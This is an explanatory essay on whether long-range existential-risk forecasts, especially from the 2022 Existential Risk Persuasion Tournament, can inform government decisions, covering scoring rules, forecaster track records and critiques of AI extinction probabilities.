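# Making long-range existential-risk forecasts useful to policymakers

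## Forecasts about 2100 and what a policy decision needs from them

Long-range existential-risk forecasts estimate the probability of human extinction, or of comparably severe disasters, over periods of decades. Most run to 2100, and most concern nuclear war, engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI). The forecasters are mainly domain experts, who specialise in one of these dangers, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-run questions. Both groups took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the subject of *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025).

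Existential-risk forecasting is meant partly to help governments decide which dangers deserve money and attention, and many forecasts now exist. For AI alone, forecasters often put the chance of human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, according to a scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, writing in Scientific American. Yet hardly anyone can point to a policy decision that rested on such a number, and the same scientist reports that the RAND team doubted the value of these predictions for policymaking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts in general, partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still does not know whether any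 particular action would change that chance.

The problem could lie in the forecasts, in how governments make decisions, or in how well the two fit together. Finding out which requires looking carefully at what forecasters are estimating and how.

### What the numbers are about

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity; the organisers of the 2022 tournament set the threshold at 10 percent within five years. A global catastrophe need not be existential, since the survivors might rebuild. A question about deaths is much easier to settle than a question about permanent collapse, because someone in 2100 could count the dead but could not know whether recovery would come in 2300.

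American law uses different definitions. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, so it excludes a permanent collapse with survivors. "Global catastrophic risk" covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum death toll. A forecaster and a federal official can therefore use the same words for different events.

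AI forecasts show most clearly how much the definition of a catastrophe matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, and a catastrophe could mean, for example, more than 1 million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more, assuming business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today means over 800 million people. Its median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1 percent if it is rapid. The panels and scenarios also differed, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap, but the second death threshold is about 800 times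 the first. An official who reads "catastrophe, 10 percent" in one briefing and "catastrophe, 0.08 percent" in the next may well conclude that the experts disagree sharply, even though they answered different questions.

### How forecasters produce and score a number

A judgmental forecast starts with a question that has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding the answer. The question resolves when the answer becomes known under those rules. These criteria are hard to write. For example, if a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity, that could reasonably count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one, or both. The question writer has to decide which before anyone forecasts.

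The forecaster then settles on a probability, usually starting with how often such events have happened before. To estimate the chance of a large natural pandemic, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four in the past hundred years, or 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰, or about 33.5 percent. The group's six forecasters considered this along with other evidence and gave lower estimates of 30, 28, 25, 24, 21.6 and 10 percent. Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters have to rely instead on arguments, analogies with smaller disasters, and estimates for the events that might lead up to it.

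The next step is to combine the individual answers, usually by taking the median (the middle value when the answers are in order), which for these six forecasters is 24.5 percent. Samotsvety instead used the geometric mean (the sixth root of the six numbers multiplied together) and got 22 percent. The two results are close here, but if the most sceptical forecaster had said 0.1 percent instead of 10, the geometric mean would have dropped to about 10 percent while the median stayed the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer the median because a few outliers have little effect on it. But the median can hide a split. If five of nine forecasters say 1 percent and four say 30 percent, the median is 1 percent, and a reader who sees only that figure will not learn that almost half the group gave a probability thirty times higher.

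Once a question resolves, the organisers can score the forecasters. Two rules dominate. Write *f* for the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. In the form that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use, for questions with two possible answers, the rules are:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Logarithmic score = ln(*f*), from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

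Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who believes *p* but reports *q* has an expected penalty of 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of this penalty with respect to *q* is 4(*q* − *p*), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

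The rules part company over rare events. The table works out the scores for four forecasts of the same unlikely event.

| Probability given to the event | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −0.105 |
| 1% | 1.960 | 0.0002 | −4.61 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | 0.000002 | −6.91 | −0.001 |
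| 0% | 2 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |

If an event happens, the Brier rule gives a penalty of 1.96 to a forecaster who put its probability at 1 percent and 2 to one who called it impossible, which is barely a difference. Under the logarithmic rule, each tenfold cut in the probability lowers the score by another 2.3 points, without limit as the probability approaches zero. A forecaster who answers 99 questions perfectly and then calls something impossible that occurs has an average Brier score of 0.02, the same as a cautious colleague who put 90 percent on the right answer every time. The first forecaster's average logarithmic score is minus infinity, and no number of later successes will change it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risk because wrongly calling an event impossible is the error that matters most there.

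Some scholars would penalise underestimates of these risks more heavily than overestimates, because they consider missing a real danger far worse than a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would instead keep the scoring symmetrical and let policymakers weigh the greater harm of a missed danger when they decide how to respond. If policymakers ignore anything below 1 percent, the three argue, researchers should educate them rather than change the forecast. This seems right, at least for forecasts meant to persuade people who do not already share the worry. An official who suspects that the scoring rewards alarming forecasts has good reason to discount them all.

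Scores on many questions also show a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Calibration therefore lets someone who doesn't know the forecaster take a stated 10 percent at face value. But a forecaster who gives every question the historical average can be well calibrated and still uninformative.

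Nobody can measure a forecaster's accuracy on extinction by 2100, because the question will resolve only once. If humanity survives the century, a forecaster who said 1 percent will get a log score of −0.010 and one who said 10 percent will get −0.105. This small difference is very weak evidence of which of them understood the danger better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The usual substitute is a forecaster's record on resolved questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions and poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what a second group of skilled forecasters will say. It gives feedback within days, but it measures agreement with other people and only indirectly measures accuracy.

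### What an official brings to the forecast

Officials have to decide what to do, and seldom have to decide how likely extinction is. When they read a forecast, they already have commitments that the forecaster may know nothing about.

The first of these is a choice among options. A health ministry might be choosing between a vaccine stockpile, better disease surveillance and stricter rules for laboratories. It can't rank the three using only a single probability of extinction from engineered pandemics. The choice also depends on values and tolerance for risk. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still reach different conclusions.

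The best choice of policy also depends on the budget. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine three policies: one costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 1 percent, another costs $100 million and cuts it by 2 percent, and the last costs $1 billion and cuts it by 5 percent. The $1 million policy reduces the risk by far the most per dollar. But an official who can choose only one policy and spend up to $100 million should take the $100 million policy, since it removes the most risk within that limit. The official could not work this out from the initial size of the risk alone.

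Legal mandates and deadlines further narrow which forecasts policymakers can use. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk, with expert estimates of both likelihood and consequences. This is a rare case of a legislature asking for the kind of number that forecasters produce. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at RAND, wrote an assessment in response. But Congress asked about the next 30 years, and a forecast for 2100 can't be converted into a 30-year forecast without an assumption about timing. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, about 4 percent would fall in the next 30 years. A forecaster who expects the danger to peak in the 2030s would say nearly 10 percent, and one who expects it after 2060 would say almost nothing. The law also calls for a new report only every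 ten years, so a forecast that just misses one report may have to wait years for the next.

Officials also have to justify their choices in public, to legislators, auditors and voters. The American statute calls for "lay explanations" of the risks alongside the technical assessments. A median forecast of 3 percent is a weak defence of a large programme unless the official can also explain why the forecasters chose that figure and what the programme would do about the risk.

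### The steps from a forecast to a decision

To change a decision, a forecast must be credible, bear on an available choice, arrive in time, make sense to its reader, and reach someone with the authority to act. If a forecast had an even chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, about 3 in 100 would meet all five. Tournaments, formal models, interviews with officials and controlled experiments each provide evidence about only some of these conditions, so any piece of evidence should be judged by which condition it bears on and how strong it is.

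Forecasts about 2100 look weakest on credibility, for the reasons already given about calibration. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts offer their best guesses. Lohn accepts that these may be the best evidence available, but adds that policymakers can ask for more than probabilities. Credibility is a matter of degree. An official might distrust a figure of 3 percent and still accept that the risk is too large to ignore, which would be enough for some decisions.

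A forecast bears on an available choice only if a different number could lead to a different action. An official who would fund disease surveillance whether the risk was 1 percent or 10 percent has no use for a study that narrows that range. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that sponsors would most like to know how far tournament data improve the odds of picking the right policy, which they call "the ultimate elusive metric". They conclude that the answer depends heavily on context, including which options policymakers think are politically feasible, what benefits they expect, and how far a shift in probability would change those expectations.

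The same authors propose a formula in which usefulness equals accuracy multiplied by rapidity of delivery, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the terms are multiplied, a perfectly accurate forecast is useless if it comes too late, as is a prompt one with no accuracy. How late a forecast can arrive and still be useful depends on the remedy. A ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous might lower the risk within months, whereas funding for AI safety research could take much longer to reduce risk. Forecasts about more distant dates leave more time to act but are less accurate.

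Policymakers need to understand a forecast as well as believe it. People have particular trouble with very small probabilities, tending to overweight a remote chance when a question draws attention to it and to ignore it otherwise. Readers given only a number also lack the reasons they would need to argue with it or repeat it to a colleague. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that officials will not be eager to sift through reams of metrics to find out what to do.

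The remaining difficulty is authority. Under the American mandate, the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new powers except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary may recommend legislation, but Congress would have to provide any new powers or money to reduce the risks.

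## Tournament evidence: what forecasters said in 2022 and how they have done since

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 people a total of 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Some questions would resolve within three years, and others ran to 2100. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted experts and superforecasters to share what they knew and try to persuade each other, and planned to compare accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the most accurate forecasters on the early questions shared a view about extinction, an official would have a reason to favour that view.

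### Who took part, and what earned them points

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The organisers recruited experts by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers chose among them based on publications and work history. They ended up with 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 people who study long-run risks in general.

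These experts were volunteers, and they probably worried more about extinction than their colleagues did. About 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard extinction caused by AI as one of the world's most urgent problems. People who dismiss the whole subject are also unlikely to spend months on it. Of the experts who took part, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament's much-quoted "expert" figure for AI extinction is the median of 29 people's forecasts. The organisers warned that their experts did not represent their fields.

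Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams that wrote up the arguments behind their numbers. The superforecasters and experts debated each other only later. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each person predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. They paid bonuses to people who both predicted well and wrote persuasive rationales. One weakness is that this rewarded participants for knowing what others thought, but not for changing their own minds. A superforecaster who learned that the AI experts' forecast was 3 percent could predict 3 percent for them, score well, and still believe the probability was much lower.

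### The forecasts for 2100

The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, compared with 9 percent and 1 percent for the median superforecaster. For questions about particular causes, extinction included any fall in the human population below 5,000. The superforecasters' medians by cause were as follows.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
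|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The ranking of risks depends on whether an official is more concerned with catastrophe or extinction. Nuclear war ranks first for catastrophe, at nearly twice the figure for AI, while AI ranks first for extinction by a factor of five. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because some funders worried that a long public discussion of pathogens could spread dangerous information.

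The group's five figures for extinction by cause also sum to about 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent it gave for extinction from any cause. The medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and the total includes causes outside these five. But an official who wants to know which programme would reduce that 1 percent can't tell from these numbers where about half of it comes from.

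Hadshar reports median AI forecasts at three dates for both groups and for the people in the top fifth at predicting others' forecasts.

| Group (number of people) | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (30, or 29 for extinction) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
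| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Relative to the size of their forecasts, the experts and superforecasters disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI extinction. The experts' probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For nuclear extinction, the nuclear experts' figure of 0.55 percent was more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 percent. The institute describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points.

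People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This may support the lower estimates, because earlier research found that people who do well at this kind of prediction, known as reciprocal scoring, also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just have known their friends' opinions. The sample of AI experts was also small, with only five people in the top fifth.

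Different views about the timing of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In the follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median forecast for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement remained.

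Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether an AI could kill everyone. Forecasters with low estimates argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would fight back. Those with high estimates replied that an AI would have many ways to do it, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

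### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion barely changed the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters, even among the most active participants. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to agree on good forecasts.

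This is puzzling because a careful person's opinion is itself evidence. A superforecaster whose forecast is 0.38 percent should raise it at least slightly after meeting a well-informed expert at 3 percent, and the expert should lower theirs, even if neither finds the other's arguments convincing. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they did not face an embarrassing score. In line with this explanation, the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

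The contrast between near and distant dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who expects dangerous AI around 2040 would reasonably give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimate of other people's forecasts is harder to explain away, because those forecasts were facts about the present and everyone had months to learn them.

Participants have offered more mundane reasons. One thought fatigue had contributed, but put more weight on the experts' tendency to overrate the risks and the superforecasters' tendency to underrate them. The same participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another never formed a connection with any of their dozen or so teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Smaller teams and live conversation might have led people to change their forecasts more. But 22 people whom the Forecasting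 Research Institute later brought together to discuss AI risk in depth also finished far apart.

Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high probabilities for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that the disagreement comes more from differing views of how fragile civilisation is than from technical facts about AI. An argument about AI alone is unlikely to change those views.

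### The record on the first 38 questions

Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the results, which it summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). Another was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table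 gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome that occurred.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad problems, to new results in research mathematics.

These results should raise trust in the experts only modestly. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than one would, and the ratio on any single question is between about two and four. The experts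 also thought each of these outcomes less likely than not.

Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, which was 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may help explain why neither group was more accurate overall.

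Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule is useful for forecasting extinction, since a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right every year until extinction happens. For shorter-range questions, though, the result suggests asking how a forecast differs from the trend and why.

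Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between forecasters. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extending the trend.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge the long-run forecasts. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

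Track records could still be relevant. Thirty-eight questions, several of them closely related, measure skill only roughly, and errors in measuring skill push any correlation towards zero. A sample of this size could also miss a weak relationship. But these results don't support arguing for a high or low extinction figure on the grounds that the better forecasters believe it.

### Evidence over ten years and more

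Three years is a short test for forecasts about 2100. Luke Muehlhauser looked for longer tests in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The grantmaker makes long-range forecasts about its own grants and wanted to know how much to rely on them. Muehlhauser searched for studies that had checked the accuracy of large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one, but found it hard to learn much from any of them.

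Many old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate "reliable" was. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, which makes it impossible to check their calibration. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range exercises had ever scored the forecasts, and the forecasters presumably had little incentive to be careful.

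The best studies that Muehlhauser found covered much shorter periods. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament for an American intelligence research agency, looked one to six months ahead. On the longer questions, superforecasters did clearly better than chance a year before the answer was known, and about as well as they did four months before. Ordinary forecasters were close to chance at a year. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a slow decline in superforecasters' accuracy over longer periods. That is a fair reading, but these results extend only a year ahead, far short of forecasts for 2100.

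A longer test ended in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked small groups of highly educated forecasters about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. One set of questions was about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test. The other, used only in 1997, was about changes to national borders through war, negotiation or secession. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

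Specialists on nuclear proliferation did well, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible). When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists, so their warnings were not simply false alarms. Even at 25 years, their average score was about 0.05. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12 percent of these cases would end in a declared nuclear power, and gave each case that probability, would have scored about 0.10.

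Specialists on borders had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas no comparable science explains when borders will shift. As in the 2022 tournament, averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

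The study is small, as the paper acknowledges. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. Their answers had to be multiples of 10 percent, which is a poor scale for rare events, and 65 percent of the answers were zero. The paper also acknowledges that the questions were easy and the period was calm. The results show that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible in at least one field, but not how common such fields are.

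In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These estimates are the study's closest equivalent to forecasts of existential risk. Proliferation specialists said 11 percent over 25 years on average, and the others said 18 percent. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40 and 42 percent, so even knowing for certain which group had the better record would hardly have changed an official's estimate.

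### Whom to trust, and about what

For questions a few years ahead, the evidence favours the median forecast of a capable group over that of any single adviser, however eminent. On AI progress, officials have some reason to give more weight to AI experts than to superforecasters, though in 2022 even the experts underestimated it. The climate results are a reason not to assume that experts in general deserve more weight than superforecasters.

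The AI experts' record on test scores is also not a good reason to trust their forecasts of extinction. Someone can predict test scores well and have no special insight into whether a very capable AI would kill people, or whether governments would stop it. Proliferation specialists could study countries that had already built bombs, and their subject rests on stable physical facts, whereas AI researchers have no past case of AI causing extinction to study, and their technology is changing quickly. These differences make the case for deferring to experts weaker for AI extinction than it was for proliferation.

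That leaves no good way to choose between 0.38 percent and 3 percent. An official can treat the two figures as a range, but the true risk may lie outside it. Some decisions would be the same at either end. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. But when the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second.

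However, these questions covered only choices among existential risks. A finance ministry has to weigh AI safety against hospitals and schools, and an eightfold difference in the probability of extinction could well change that choice.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and covers global temperatures, the cost of green hydrogen, American spending on computer research and the number of major public health emergencies. The results will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold distinctive views about extinction, which can't be determined from the questions resolved so far. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and experts 9 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only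 about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought it unlikely.

The outcome of the 2030 extinction questions will provide almost no evidence about whether AI experts or superforecasters are right, because nearly all of their disagreement concerns later years. AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.02 percent by 2030 and 3 percent for the century, while superforecasters put it at 0.0001 percent and 0.38 percent. Even an early arrival of AGI would settle only part of the disagreement, since the experts' risk estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

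## Arguments over whether governments should act on probabilities that cannot be checked

Nobody can yet show whether 0.38 percent or 3 percent is closer to the true chance of extinction from AI, and some critics conclude that governments should use neither figure. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such forecasts "far too unreliable to be useful for policy, and in fact highly misleading". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

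1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable model, or by offering a personal judgment backed by a good track record.
2. None of these works for AI extinction.
3. A government that imposes costs on people must be able to explain its grounds to them.
4. Therefore governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

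Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that current estimates of extinction risk lack support, and they allow that this could change. They do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and they think companies may find them helpful. They also largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities.

### Past events, models and judgment

Most risk estimates start from a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. A car insurer might use accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent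 AI or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past events may not be enough for a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a trend that researchers had found in the death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate very seriously, because the trend held over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it over a further ten-millionfold range. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

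A good model can sometimes support a probability estimate when there are too few past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk has no equivalent model, since the main unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control.

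Splitting the path to extinction into steps and multiplying their probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won, and Silver had probably failed to account for how success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

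The remaining basis for these forecasts is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found few quantitative models. Some forecasters imagined an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. The critics think people with no special knowledge speculate in much the same way.

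Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and also for a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way. Anyone who wants to know how much the speaker knows can ask. This is a good defence of stating the number, but an official does have to ask. For AI extinction, there is little evidence and informed people disagree widely.

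### How long a track record would need to be

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust through past accuracy, but rare events make accuracy hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. The table shows the probability of each result under each forecast.

| Events that happen, out of 100 | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 0.1% |
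|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
| One | 37% | 9% |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.5% |

If nothing happens, the record favours the lower forecast by only about 2.5 to one, so someone who began with no preference should be about 71 percent confident in it. Two or more events would favour the higher forecast by more than 50 to one, but even if the true rate is 1 percent, this happens only about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, the higher forecast implies ten events and the lower implies one, and the count would identify the right forecaster about 98 percent of the time. The 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions by mid-2025.

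Narayanan and Kapoor describe a harder test, in which the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that it reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

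The example overstates the difficulty because its forecasters answer different sets of questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under the logarithmic rule, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events that rare. A tournament of only rare events could therefore expose the overestimate with about 1,000 questions.

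Finding 1,000 questions that test the right skill is the more serious obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor would not take a prediction that aliens will land within a year more seriously just because the forecaster had an excellent record on elections. A record of forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies would be little more relevant to forecasting extinction from AI.

Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Statisticians have shown that a forecast can pass standard calibration tests and still be unreliable about extremes, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a separate test for extreme events. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) discusses penalising forecasting models for this kind of error during training. Both methods need data on past extremes. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that scores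 on yes-or-no questions are poor measures of how well someone predicts losses that vary enormously in size. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict how often wars break out without knowing how many people they will kill.

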